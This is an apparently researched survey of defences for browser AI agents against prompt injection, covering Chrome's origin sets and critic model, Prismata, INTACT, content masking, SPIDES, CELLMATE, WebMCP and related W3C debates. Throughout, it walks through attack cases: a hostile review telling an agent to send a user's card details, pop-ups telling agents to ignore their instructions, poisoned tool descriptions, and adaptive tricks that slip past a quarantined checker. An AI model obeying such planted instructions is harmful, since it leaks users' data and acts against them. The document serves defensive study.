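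They answer that the attacker can only choose among actions the program already contains. A routine step such as closing a cookie notice is easy to exploit because it appears in so many programs. A program that transfers money may contain several specific checks, and the attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. In the program for Thursday's meeting, no branch touches the invoices, so a false reply can at most move the meeting to the wrong time.

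## Confining browser agents by origin and page structure

A browser agent works in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to a bank, a mailbox and several shops. It looks at a page, clicks, types or goes to a new address, and then looks again. The browser's same-origin policy stops code on one site from reading another site's pages. But an agent doesn't need code to move information between sites, because everything it has read stays in its context window.

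Suppose the agent pays a bill on one site, and the user then asks it to answer a post on a forum. A hostile comment on the forum contains an instruction to include the card details the agent used earlier. If the agent complies, the same-origin policy doesn't block the leak, because the agent types the details into a form and no script on one site accesses the other.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five browser agents and six models for leaks like this one and found them in all five agents. Some leaks needed no attacker. For example, a page can embed another site's page in an iframe. If the user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box on that page, the agent may include what it read in the iframe, which gives the embedded site's data to the site that embedded it.

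The paper's remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and passes the labels on to whatever the agent writes. Before the agent puts data from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard asks the user for permission. It eliminated the leaks in the paper's benchmark and added between 2% and 6% to the running time.

But people often use an agent precisely to move information between sites. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants laptop specifications from several retailers compiled in a note-taking application. SOPGuard would interrupt this harmless task, yet it wouldn't stop an agent from posting a user's private account details in a public comment on the same site. The paper concludes that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users.

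### A click has no fixed meaning

CaMeL can check a call such as `send_mail(to=address, body=invoice)` because the call specifies the action and the recipient. A browser agent's call may be only `click(101)`, where the number identifies an element on the page.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the web entanglement problem, using an online shop, shopping.com, as an example. A policy can't simply allow or forbid clicking, because the same kind of click could complete a purchase, send a reply to a review or open an advertisement. To find out what a particular click does, software has to read the page around the button, which may contain an attacker's text that could mislead the software too.

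In one example, Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from shopping.com. Eve has posted a review that tells the agent to reply to it with Alice's card details. The review, the reply form and the purchase button all come from the same origin, and Eve can collect the card details by reading the reply, without needing a website of her own.

### Chrome's origin sets and critic

Google's design for Chrome limits which sites an agent can use for each task, and adds a second model to check what it does there. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists, together called Agent Origin Sets:

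- **Read-only origins** are those whose content the agent may read.
- **Read-writable origins** are those where it may also click and type.

If a user asks an agent to add a recipe's ingredients to a basket on a grocer's website, the browser can let the agent only read the recipe site but both read and write to the grocer's. The browser keeps content from other origins, including advertisers' frames, away from the model. Malicious instructions in the recipe page might still take control of the agent, but it could pass data only to the grocer and couldn't open the user's banking site.

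The agent's planning model can propose another origin, but a gating function has to approve it. The gating function judges whether the origin is relevant to the task. It never receives page content, so an attacker can't use a page to give it instructions. Chrome applies the same check when a page sends the browser to a new origin. When the model composes an address, ordinary code allows the address only if it is known and public, because a new address could contain private data.

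The second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner chooses to decide whether it serves the user's goal. The critic can veto the action and tell the planner to try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Like the gating function, the critic receives no unfiltered web content, only a description of the proposed action. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one.

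The origin sets would make little difference for Alice, because her agent has to read and click on shopping.com. The critic might detect that replying to a review doesn't help to buy a bow tie, but that depends on how well the description explains the click. The planner that proposed the click has already read Eve's instructions, so attackers may be able to influence what the critic judges even though they can't address it directly.

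Chrome's agent also asks for confirmation before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It tries to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. It uses a fixed list to identify sensitive sites, but relies partly on a model to recognise consequential actions. Parker doesn't give an attack success rate for any of these layers, so it's hard to tell how much each one contributes.

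Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable origins. Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. It launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026) reports that auto browse began as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States.

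*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026), published in April, reports that the security team was tuning the defences based on real use. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August, describes the critic and the restriction to relevant origins as pillars of Chrome's protection, but doesn't mention a separate read-only list. Google has therefore publicly confirmed the general approach, but not that the read-only part of the December design has reached users.

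### What an origin leaves out

Eve's review has shopping.com's origin although shopping.com didn't write it. Much of what outside companies add to a page also has the page's origin. If an advertiser's script adds a button to a shop's page, the script runs with the same permissions as the shop's own scripts, and the browser gives the button the shop's origin.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) measured how often this happens by visiting the home pages of 1,270 popular websites and recording which script created or changed each element (a piece of the page, such as a button, heading or paragraph). The browser attributed an average of 10.0% of a page's elements to third parties, compared with 22.7% according to the recordings. Across all the pages, the browser wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

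Many of these elements are interactive. The browser's attribution missed 90.3% of the third-party elements that a user can type into and 92.2% of those that can submit a form. On one site, an advertiser's script had inserted a "Buy Now" button into the site's own page. Chrome's agent wouldn't see an unrelated advertisement in a separate frame, but it could see this button, and the origin wouldn't show that an advertiser had made it.

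The 58.7% figure probably somewhat overstates outside content. Iqbal's method identifies a party by its registered domain, so it counts samsclubimages.com as an outside party on the Sam's Club website, even though Sam's Club uses that domain for its own files. The finding still weakens any check that relies on origin alone, because a script can bring outside content into a page without changing the page's origin.

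### Prismata and the hostile review

Prismata, published in July 2026, works out who wrote each part of a page and limits what the agent can do with that part. It requires no help from websites. It classifies each part as coming from the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, or outsiders such as advertisers.

A web page is a tree in which each element sits inside another. Part of shopping.com might look like this:

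```
page
├── account menu
│   └── [Reset password]
├── product: silk bow tie
│   └── [Add to cart]
├── section: Customer reviews
│   └── Eve's review
│       ├── text with the hostile instruction
│       └── [Reply]
└── advertisement
```

Before Alice's agent receives the page, Prismata processes it in four steps:

1. A model reads Alice's request, without the page, and decides which kinds of content the task needs. Finding the best-reviewed bow tie requires reviews but no advertisements, so Prismata removes the advertisement.

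2. Another model, called the action gate, considers each button, link and form field separately. It receives Alice's request and the path from the top of the tree to that element. For the password button, the path runs through the account menu. Eve's review isn't on it, so Eve can't influence the decision. The model should find that the task doesn't involve passwords, and Prismata disables the button.

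3. A third check works down the tree and labels each layer before it looks inside. It reaches the heading "Customer reviews" before Eve's text, and labels everything beneath as user content. Alice's agent needs this content, so Prismata leaves it readable but disables its controls, including the reply button.

4. Ordinary code gives each element the stricter of the permissions from steps 2 and 3. It shows the agent the filtered page and rejects any click on a disabled element.

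Alice's agent still reads Eve's instruction and may try to follow it, but it can't send the reply. Eve could also write a fake review that persuades the agent to choose a poor bow tie. Prismata doesn't address this, because reading reviews and adding a product to the basket are both part of the task.

The third step borrows from the Biba model, a 1977 scheme for protecting the integrity of data. An element can never receive more trust than the element that contains it, and text further down the tree can't change a label that Prismata has already assigned. The method may fail if an attacker's text lies on the path to a button and nothing above the text indicates that untrusted content follows, because the labelling models then have to read the text before assigning a label.

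Villa and colleagues checked how common this is on 5,664 pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these pieces contained something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no warning sign above it. That is 0.1% of all the untrusted content, but 8.7% of the cases in which the weakness could matter. Most of the 94 involved ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built website, and the other 15 involved buttons or other controls. Language models did much of the classifying, so the counts may contain errors.

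Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena, a benchmark with realistic copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and each attack used a pop-up to lure it to a malicious site. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the hostile content.

| Test | Attack success without / with Prismata | Tasks completed without / with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
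| No attack | – | 29.9% / 26.6% |
| Pop-up offers a shortcut | 63.9% / 2.1% | 11.2% / 24.4% |
| Pop-up announces that the task is complete | 92.5% / 0.0% | 2.3% / 24.8% |
| Pop-up tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% / 0.7% | 4.5% / 23.0% |

The reduction is large, but pop-ups are a favourable test because they imitate outside advertising, which Prismata can remove completely whenever a task doesn't need it. Prismata can't do the same with Eve's review when the task depends on reviews.

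A closer test came from WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks in forum comments and software issue reports. One of its attacks, which tries to change the email address on the user's account, succeeded in one of 21 attempts without Prismata and in none with it. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Villa and colleagues also tried adaptive versions of the three pop-up attacks on 20 tasks. These succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without Prismata and never with it.

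Prismata moderately reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, from 29.9% to 26.6%, so the agent lost about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Running 20 tasks cost $1.62 instead of $1.11, even though Prismata reused many of its earlier decisions about similar pages. Prismata also works only on text, so it does not cover instructions hidden in images.

### INTACT and planning one element at a time

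INTACT, which Iqbal published in October 2026, uses the record of which script created or changed each element. Its planner also decides about each element separately, without seeing the text of any other. A conventional planner reads the whole page, so text in one place can lead to a click somewhere else.

When the task is to search the Sam's Club website for paper towels, the planner receives roughly this for the search button:

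```
task:     Search Sam's Club for paper towels.
so far:   typed into a field, 2 elements back, same form
element:  <button aria-label="Search">
```

The planner should decide to click. Ordinary code then ties this decision to the search button, and the planner cannot name a different one. The code also checks that the element allows the action. For example, it would reject a click on a heading outside any link or button, whatever instructions the heading contained. If the element belongs to a third party, INTACT prompts the user before acting.

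Some pages have thousands of elements, so INTACT first splits the page into pieces of about 1,500 characters and picks the one best suited to the task. An attacker can influence this choice because the model reads whole pieces at this stage. A wrong choice can make the task fail, but it doesn't let the attacker name a button to click.

Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real web pages and instructed the model to follow any injected instructions it found. The test therefore measures what the design prevents after the model is compromised. The conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks, while 12.8% got past INTACT's planner. Those that got past INTACT's planner could take effect only if the user consented.

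INTACT did best against hostile notes with instructions to use a different element. Only eight of these 545 attacks got past its planner. The other 546 attacks used a hostile input field with a request to type in data from elsewhere on the page. Of these, 132 got through in some form, but INTACT never copied the data, because the decision about the field didn't include that data. The conventional planner copied it in 345 cases. When an attack got through, INTACT usually proposed clicking a "Continue" button next to the hostile field, because the button looked like the next step of an ordinary form.

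A user might well approve such a click, since a "Continue" button looks much less alarming than the dangerous command that most of Anthropic's testers approved. INTACT would at least interrupt users rarely. It would have had no reason to do so in 979 of the 1,091 tasks without an attack, and about half of the remaining tasks involved dialogs about cookies or consent.

The isolation also removes information the agent may need. INTACT's planner can't compare values across elements, so it couldn't find Alice's best-reviewed bow tie. Its plans lacked 530 of the 1,752 steps in the conventional plans, although many of the missing steps weren't essential.

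A language model judged whether the elements in each plan suited the task. It rated only the conventional plan appropriate for 40 tasks (3.7%), but reached no verdict on roughly a third of each planner's plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the true loss could be larger.

INTACT was also slower, with a median planning time of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that making many of the decisions in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

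### Hiding the untrusted parts

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep hostile text away from the planning model by replacing each untrusted part of the page with a placeholder. The agent can still see the layout and the site's own text, and it can ask a quarantined model about one placeholder at a time. The quarantined model must answer with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list.

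Alice's agent could query the quarantined model for each review's star rating, which must be a whole number from one to five. Eve's instruction might make the quarantined model report the wrong number, but the instruction itself can't reach the planner. Unlike CaMeL, the agent also doesn't have to write a complete program in advance, because it sees each page before it chooses its next step.

On ten websites built for the test, the masked agents completed about as many tasks as undefended ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a service for software projects, four of the 41 task types required names, email addresses or other free text from untrusted content. The agent could complete these only if the user approved the text first.

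Nikolić and colleagues tested the protection with strengthened versions of the attacks from WASP, because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The new versions succeeded in 17% of cases against an undefended agent, 8% against one with a warning in its prompt, and none against the masked agent. When the researchers deliberately labelled one hostile element as trusted, the masked agent's rate rose to 6%. The samples were small and the error ranges wide, but the last result shows that the guarantee depends on correct labels.

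The main experiments assume that each website's owner supplies the labels. The researchers labelled three real websites by hand, which took 15 to 30 short rules per site. If the owner doesn't supply any labels, a model can infer them from a copy of the page with its text removed, so an attacker can't use the page's text to influence the result. The model missed no untrusted groups of elements on Reddit. On Booking.com and GitLab, the groups it missed made up 5.8% and 8.5% of all those that either the model or the researchers marked.

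SPIDES, published in October 2026, adds rules about who may read the data. It applies the two kinds of label from FIDES to parts of a web page:

| Part of the shopping page | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Yes | anyone |
| Eve's review | No | anyone |
| Alice's saved card | Yes | Alice, shopping.com |

The website's operator supplies these labels, and the user decides which operators to trust. SPIDES treats everything on other websites as untrusted and public. It also assumes that the user has accounts only on trusted websites.

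This assumption gives SPIDES a simple rule for clicks. Any click on a trusted website might use Alice's account, so SPIDES allows the click only if no untrusted data could have influenced it. A click on an untrusted website can't use her account but might leak data. SPIDES allows it if untrusted data had no influence, or if that website may read all the data involved. Otherwise, SPIDES asks the user.

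The rule is safe but can be inconvenient. A quarantined model could compare the bow ties' reviews, but its answer would stay hidden from the planner. To choose a product, the planner would have to reveal the answer, and SPIDES would then treat the planner's whole context as untrusted. Alice would have to approve every later click on shopping.com during that task.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues built a set of 28 linked websites called MicroNet, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They made the attacks unusually strong: in most of them, if the attacker's instruction reached the planning model, the test replaced the model's response with whatever actions the attacker wanted. Across five models, the results were:

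| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% |
| SPIDES | 0% |

The attacks that got past Untrusted Content Masking all misled the agent with false data rather than instructions. Agents using SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. SPIDES lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from about 91% to 86.1%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from about 58% to 67.1%, partly because SPIDES hid login details and other private material that had caused safety filters to block the undefended agent.

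MicroNet is a good test of the rules SPIDES enforces, but its conditions favored SPIDES. Its designers built the websites, labeled every element correctly, and assumed a user who never approves a harmful request. The last assumption matters more for SPIDES than for SOPGuard, because SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard requested 0.22.

### Comparing the assumptions

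The designs would treat Eve's review differently because they identify untrusted content in different ways:

| Design | How it identifies untrusted content | What happens to Eve's review |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin sets | By the origin of a page or frame | The agent reads it as part of shopping.com |
| Prismata | A model infers the author from the page's structure | The agent can read it but not use its controls |
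| INTACT | Code records which script created or changed each element | It counts as shopping.com's own, but its text can't affect decisions about other elements |
| Untrusted Content Masking | The website labels it, or a model infers the labels | The planner sees a placeholder |
| SPIDES | A trusted website labels it | The planner sees a placeholder until it reveals the text |

No model makes INTACT's record, so an attacker's text can't easily influence it. But the record identifies the script that created an element, and someone else may have written the words. If shopping.com serves Eve's review itself, INTACT treats the review as trusted. The review could then lead the planner to click a link inside it, and INTACT wouldn't ask Alice for consent.

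Prismata has roughly the opposite weakness. It can recognise a review from the heading above it, but may mistake an advertiser's button for the shop's own if the page's structure doesn't distinguish them. Iqbal makes the same criticism of Untrusted Content Masking, and suggests that other defences could build on INTACT's record. A system that used both the record and the page's structure might catch both Eve's review and the button, but nobody has tested this combination.

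Labels from the website's owner can be more accurate, since the owner of shopping.com knows that customers write its reviews. But the owner may not know what an advertiser's script will add after the page loads. Iqbal also doubts that enough websites would supply labels, pointing to the slow and incomplete adoption of Content Security Policy.

The published attack rates don't show which design is safest. Prismata's 0.7% is the share of pop-up attacks that succeeded against an ordinary model, while INTACT's 12.8% counts requests for consent from a model that had been instructed to obey attackers. SPIDES's 0% follows from its rules if the labels and the user's decisions are right. A fair comparison would test the designs with the same attacks, the same model and realistic labels, including some wrong ones.

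Prismata, Untrusted Content Masking and SPIDES all assume that the website has prevented cross-site scripting. If Eve could run code on shopping.com, her script could move her text out of the review section or change its label. INTACT has a similar problem, because its recording code runs alongside the page's scripts, which could tamper with it. Iqbal suggests moving that code into the browser, where page scripts couldn't alter it. The other three designs still need the website to escape its reviews properly and to set a strict Content Security Policy in case the escaping fails.

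## Policies declared by websites, and the prospects for a standard

Untrusted Content Masking and SPIDES both rely on a website's owner to label which parts of a page an agent can trust. The owner could instead describe what the website can do, so that the browser can refuse anything the user's task doesn't need. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, which they built as a Chrome extension. It is one of the published designs closest in form to Content Security Policy (CSP), because the website publishes a file and the browser enforces rules based on it.

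### Requests instead of clicks

CELLMATE doesn't control clicks, because a click has no fixed meaning and an agent can do the same thing in many ways. In an early experiment, an agent that couldn't go directly to the website Hacker News searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

An agent usually can't buy, delete or post anything on a website without an HTTP request, the message a browser sends to the site's server. Requests have more stable meanings than clicks. On GitLab, for example, a request that submits data to the address ending in `user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggered it.

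A website using CELLMATE publishes an agent sitemap, a file that lists its security-relevant requests and gives each a name. Part of Amazon's might look like this:

```
GET   /gp/cart/view.html*               ViewCart
POST  /cart*                            UpdateCart
POST  /checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*    PlaceOrder
```

The website's developers, or another trusted party such as a company's administrator, use these names to write policies. Each policy allows an action, allows it under a condition, or denies it. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the policies the task needs and the user confirms them. The extension then checks every request the agent's browser session makes and, by default, blocks requests to unrelated websites.

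This would protect Alice from Eve's hostile review. Comparing bow ties and ordering one doesn't involve replying to reviews, so the chosen policies shouldn't allow the reply request. The browser would then block the reply even if Eve had complete control of the agent, and CELLMATE wouldn't have to identify who wrote the review.

### A spending limit at checkout

Suppose the user asks an agent to check out an Amazon cart if the total is no more than $50. The model selects a policy for viewing the cart and another called `purchase_amount_leq`, and sets the second one's limit to 50. The check then works as follows:

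1. The agent opens the checkout page. The total appears only on the page and not in the order request, so the sitemap specifies where on the page to find it. The extension stores the total, because the page will be gone by the time the browser sends the request.
2. The agent clicks the order button. The extension intercepts the request and recognises it as `PlaceOrder`.
3. Ordinary code compares the stored total with the limit. It allows an order for $49 and blocks one for $60.

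An agent could get around the simple rule by placing two orders for $49 each, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one order. The extension may also still have the old total if the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out. Amazon prevents this by disabling its order button until the new total appears. For websites that don't, Meng and colleagues added a program that slows the agent down, which they consider a temporary solution.

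### A model still chooses the policy

A forum can send the same CSP header to every reader because the scripts its pages need don't depend on what the reader wants. But whether an agent should be able to place an order depends on what its user wants, so a website can only supply several policies to choose from. CELLMATE uses a language model to make that choice. The model sees the user's request and the policy descriptions but no page content, so a hostile page can't influence the choice, though the model can still choose wrongly.

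Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 tasks. The last row covers the retail tasks for which the model also had to fill in a value, such as a price limit:

| Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (149) | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Travel (36) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Version control (24) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Retail, policies and values (32) | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |

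All three models chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in each category, but two of them made more mistakes when they also had to fill in values. In one error, the user wanted a new wishlist containing a sofa under $300, but the model chose a price-limited policy for adding items to the shopping cart. Other errors gave the agent too few permissions, which would make the task fail, or too many, which would allow an attacker to do more.

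The tasks were also clearer than many real requests because the researchers had rewritten them to name the website naturally and include realistic limits. CELLMATE rejects a request such as "purchase a coffee maker" because it doesn't specify a shop. Users who read the dialog carefully can correct the model's choice before they confirm it.

### What the WASP test covered

The attacks in the WASP benchmark were too weak to test CELLMATE properly. When Meng and colleagues repeated them without a defence, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. The researchers therefore wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out WASP's attack goals for GitLab, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked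 all 12 attacks.

This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but it doesn't show how often CELLMATE would stop attacks in general, because every script needed an action that the policy excluded. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, where the agent has permission to comment and the harm comes from the comment's content. CELLMATE doesn't track where the data in a request came from, and it doesn't cover WebSockets, the continuous connections that many websites use for live updates.

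The checks added little delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 15% longer with 300. An agent usually spends much more time waiting for its language model.

### WebMCP's tools for agents

*WebMCP* is a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, edited by engineers at Microsoft and Google. It would let a web page offer tools to agents. Each tool is a JavaScript function with a name, a description in ordinary language and a defined set of inputs. An agent could call something like `add_to_cart(product, quantity)` instead of searching the page for a button. WebMCP is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an existing protocol for connecting agents to tools.

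A call to a named tool is easier to check against a policy than a click, but the website writes the tool's name and description, and the function may do something else. In its response to the proposal, the team behind WebKit, Safari's browser engine, pointed out that the specification offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior" (quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*).

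In its June 2026 guidance for agent developers, Google warns of two kinds of attack. A malicious manifest hides instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. In a contaminated output, a legitimate tool returns hostile text that someone else wrote, as when a tool for reading reviews returns Eve's. Google recommends limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task and rejecting tool outputs that are too long. It also advises developers to assume that a tool can change something unless the website has clearly marked it as read-only, though a hostile website can apply that label falsely.

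Websites can also attach a hint that marks a tool's output as untrusted. Google lists this hint among its deterministic safeguards, but developers are supposed to explain it in the model's system instructions, which the model may not follow. Websites can set a firmer limit on who uses their tools with Chrome's `exposedTo` setting, which, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, restricts a tool to origins the website trusts.

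### Several scripts with one list of tools

A shop's own code and its advertisers' scripts often share an origin, and under the WebMCP draft they also share one list of tools. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that an advertiser's script could remove the shop's checkout tool or replace it with the advertiser's. The agent couldn't tell the difference, because the list doesn't show which script registered each tool.

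WebMCP-Phalanx has two layers of protection. In the first, the browser issues a secret credential for each tool, and a script must present it to remove or replace that tool. Attempts to tamper with tools in this way succeeded all 20 times when the tools had no credentials and never when they did. The researchers simulated the browser's part with JavaScript, so a version built into a browser could be harder to tamper with.

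The credential proves who controls a tool, but not whether the shop trusts them. An advertiser's script can register a hostile tool of its own and receive a perfectly valid credential for it. The second layer therefore uses a quarantined model to read descriptions and outputs before the main agent does. The next table shows how many of 80 attacks succeeded:

| Defence | Instruction in a description | Instruction in an output |
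|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| The browser's trust labels alone | 71 | 38 |
| Fixed rules that strip the text | 25 | 2 |
| Quarantined model | 0 | 2 |

The labels alone barely helped, because every tool with a credential looked legitimate. In another test, removing the old page's tools when the agent moved to a new page lowered the attack success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the tools' hostile outputs were still in the agent's conversation history. When the system also treated those outputs as invalid, no attack succeeded.

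The quarantined model did much worse against an adaptive attacker who knew its instructions. This attacker got past it with 15 of 16 hostile descriptions, usually after one rewrite, by moving the instruction into the tool's name. The agent could then call the tool before the quarantined model finished inspecting. Lee and colleagues suggest delaying each call until the system has checked all the text the agent can see, but they didn't test this.

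The researchers also recommend two changes to WebMCP. Browsers should keep a reliable record of which script registered each tool, and websites should declare which scripts they trust, much as they do with CSP. A browser can detect that a shop's site loaded an advertiser's script, but only the shop knows whether that script should be able to offer a checkout tool. They haven't tested the declaration. It could repeat a weakness of CSP's host lists, since a shop that approved a script would presumably approve every tool the script might register.

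### Policies written into the context window

Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) also compare part of their design to CSP in *A2AS*, a security framework for agents developed by contributors from Amazon, Google, Meta, Salesforce and other companies. But A2AS puts its policy in the model's context window, as general warnings about untrusted text and rules for the particular application. One example rule, for a mail assistant, is "This read-only app must not modify or send emails."

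The paper's comparison of the general warnings to CSP is misleading, because a browser enforces CSP without relying on the script it is checking. In A2AS, the model has to apply the rule while it reads a stranger's email, and text in the email may cause it to ignore the rule. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret the rules differently and that small models may not reason well enough to follow them. They state that the warnings significantly reduce successful attacks, but report no experiments.

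The behaviour certificate, another part of A2AS, has more in common with CSP. It lists the tools, files and commands an agent may use, and code outside the model enforces it. If the certificate excludes the tool for sending mail, the assistant can't forward the invoices even if it ignores every written rule. But the certificate is issued by the agent's developer or the organisation using the agent, and they may not know what each request on somebody else's website does. CELLMATE relies on the website to provide that information.

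### Whose interests a label serves

At a W3C session on 12 November 2025, participants discussed how websites and browsers might cooperate to protect agents. One participant wanted to decide first which threats to defend against, and then perhaps "get to a CSP structure where we have a cooperative environment," according to the draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (W3C, 2025).

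Others doubted that websites would cooperate honestly. One developer pointed out that a publisher who doesn't want AI systems to collect its articles would label all its content untrusted and all its advertisements trusted. The developer later added that publishers have good reason to give people who browse with agents a bad experience.

Participants also disagreed about how much harm a false label could do. One argued that labels help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one piece of sensitive content and can find it without labels, while a defender must protect all of it. A label that only steers an agent away from something also seemed harmless to this participant. Another replied that a browser can't distinguish an honest website's labels from a hostile one's, and that steering an agent away is harmful if it hides the information the user wanted. For example,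 a shop could label its real price unsafe and leave the agent with a higher one.

Even when a website labels its content honestly, the labels can hinder legitimate tasks. An agent that helps a disabled person fill in a form may need to read fields the website has marked as sensitive. Labels can also be too general. Someone planning a trip might want an agent to notice an advertisement for a cheap flight but ignore one with a fake virus warning, and the label "advertisement" alone would cover both.

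CSP mostly avoids these conflicts because a website uses it to restrict its own pages. A forum that blocks unknown scripts, for example, protects both itself and its readers. A label for agents restricts software that works for the reader, who may want different things from the publisher. W3C's note *User Agents* (2026) states that a browser or other user agent serves its user, not other parties. By that principle, a browser should ignore a label that works against its user, though it would first have to recognise that the label does so.

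Agent sitemaps leave less room for this kind of abuse, since website owners use them to describe requests rather than to judge content. An owner could still misuse the accompanying policies, for instance by offering none that lets an agent cancel a subscription. CELLMATE lets other trusted parties write policies, which could help if they knew the website well enough.

### Whether websites would do the work

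Meng and colleagues expect websites to cooperate because developers already publish CSP headers and files that guide search engines, and want to protect their customers. They compare writing a sitemap to documenting a programming interface. They wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions.

Iqbal's doubts about whether enough websites would supply labels apply to sitemaps too. Only about a fifth of websites have a CSP, and many of those policies don't control scripts. Meng and colleagues similarly argue against waiting for websites to offer MCP tools, noting that encrypted connections took about two decades to reach most websites. They consider sitemaps more practical because websites wouldn't have to change how they work, but somebody would still have to write and maintain a sitemap for each site.

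Outside maintainers could write sitemaps for websites, much as they maintain EasyList, a filter list for ad blockers. Keeping the sitemaps accurate would be harder. The researchers' sitemap for Amazon finds the order total by taking the fourth item in a list on the checkout page, so a small redesign could break the spending limit. They recommend that Amazon give the total a permanent identifier, which would require the website's help. When a sitemap is wrong or incomplete, the user has only the protection that agents have today.

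Websites seem willing to do some work for agents. By early August 2026, pages in Chrome's public trial of WebMCP had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times, according to Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the proposal's main contacts. The figure counts registrations rather than websites, so a few busy shops could account for much of the total. Shops also have a stronger commercial reason to offer tools that help agents buy things than to publish rules that stop them.

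### What W3C had standardised by late 2026

The WebMCP draft is not a W3C standard, nor is it on the W3C standards track. In October 2026, Chrome (2026) still described it as subject to change. Grigsby (2026) reports in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* that the Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June. The team would rather improve the shared markup of web pages, which would also help people and assistive technology. But Mozilla has shown interest and is discussing changes with the proposal's editors.

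W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews how proposals would affect the web as a whole, took up WebMCP in June 2026. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of that review, includes a disagreement about who should solve the security problems. Farolino argued that agents already use the web and can carry private data from one website to another, so the solution has to come from outside WebMCP. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG replied that building WebMCP into the web before anyone had solved these problems would make the situation worse.

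Farolino is right that a programming interface inside one page can't stop an agent from typing a user's private data into another page. But WebMCP also creates new problems, such as a shared list of tools that makes it possible for an advertiser's script to replace a shop's checkout tool. The specification could address that tampering directly.

By 20 August, W3C's security and privacy groups had begun their own reviews, and W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) mentions a draft threat model. The TAG's review was still unfinished on 26 October. Its members hadn't agreed on how WebMCP would affect the web's architecture, but they listed concerns that should be addressed before it ships. One was that websites might offer agents functions that people and screen readers couldn't reach. The TAG also planned a separate document on the security, privacy and identity questions that agents raise.

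A finished WebMCP standard still wouldn't be an equivalent of CSP. It would let a website describe what an agent can do there, but not set rules for the agent's behavior, and one TAG member noted that the permission layer was still missing. Another W3C community group, which Wolfgang Wimmer proposed in March 2026, wants to let websites publish machine-readable policies for agents. According to W3C, existing technologies such as `robots.txt` and AIPREF cover how content is collected and used, but not how agents act. The group plans to start from a proposal called the Agent-to-Web Framework. Anyone with a W3C account can join such a group, so its existence doesn't mean browser makers have agreed to enforce the policies it writes.

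## Harm that stays within permitted actions

Even if every browser enforced agent policies perfectly, an agent could still do harm with the actions its policy allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a good pair of headphones for no more than $150, and a policy like CELLMATE's allows one order up to that amount. The shop has two pairs with the same specifications and ratings, one for $130 and one for $147. The description of the $147 pair calls it the shop's best-selling model, and the agent buys it. The browser allows the order because the total is under the limit.

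This case supports a general argument against relying on policies about actions:

1. A useful agent has to let untrusted content influence its choices.
2. Some harmful choices are the same kind of action as good ones.
3. A policy that checks only the kind of action can't tell them apart.

If all three premises are true, some manipulation will get past any such policy.

### Testing the argument on the headphones

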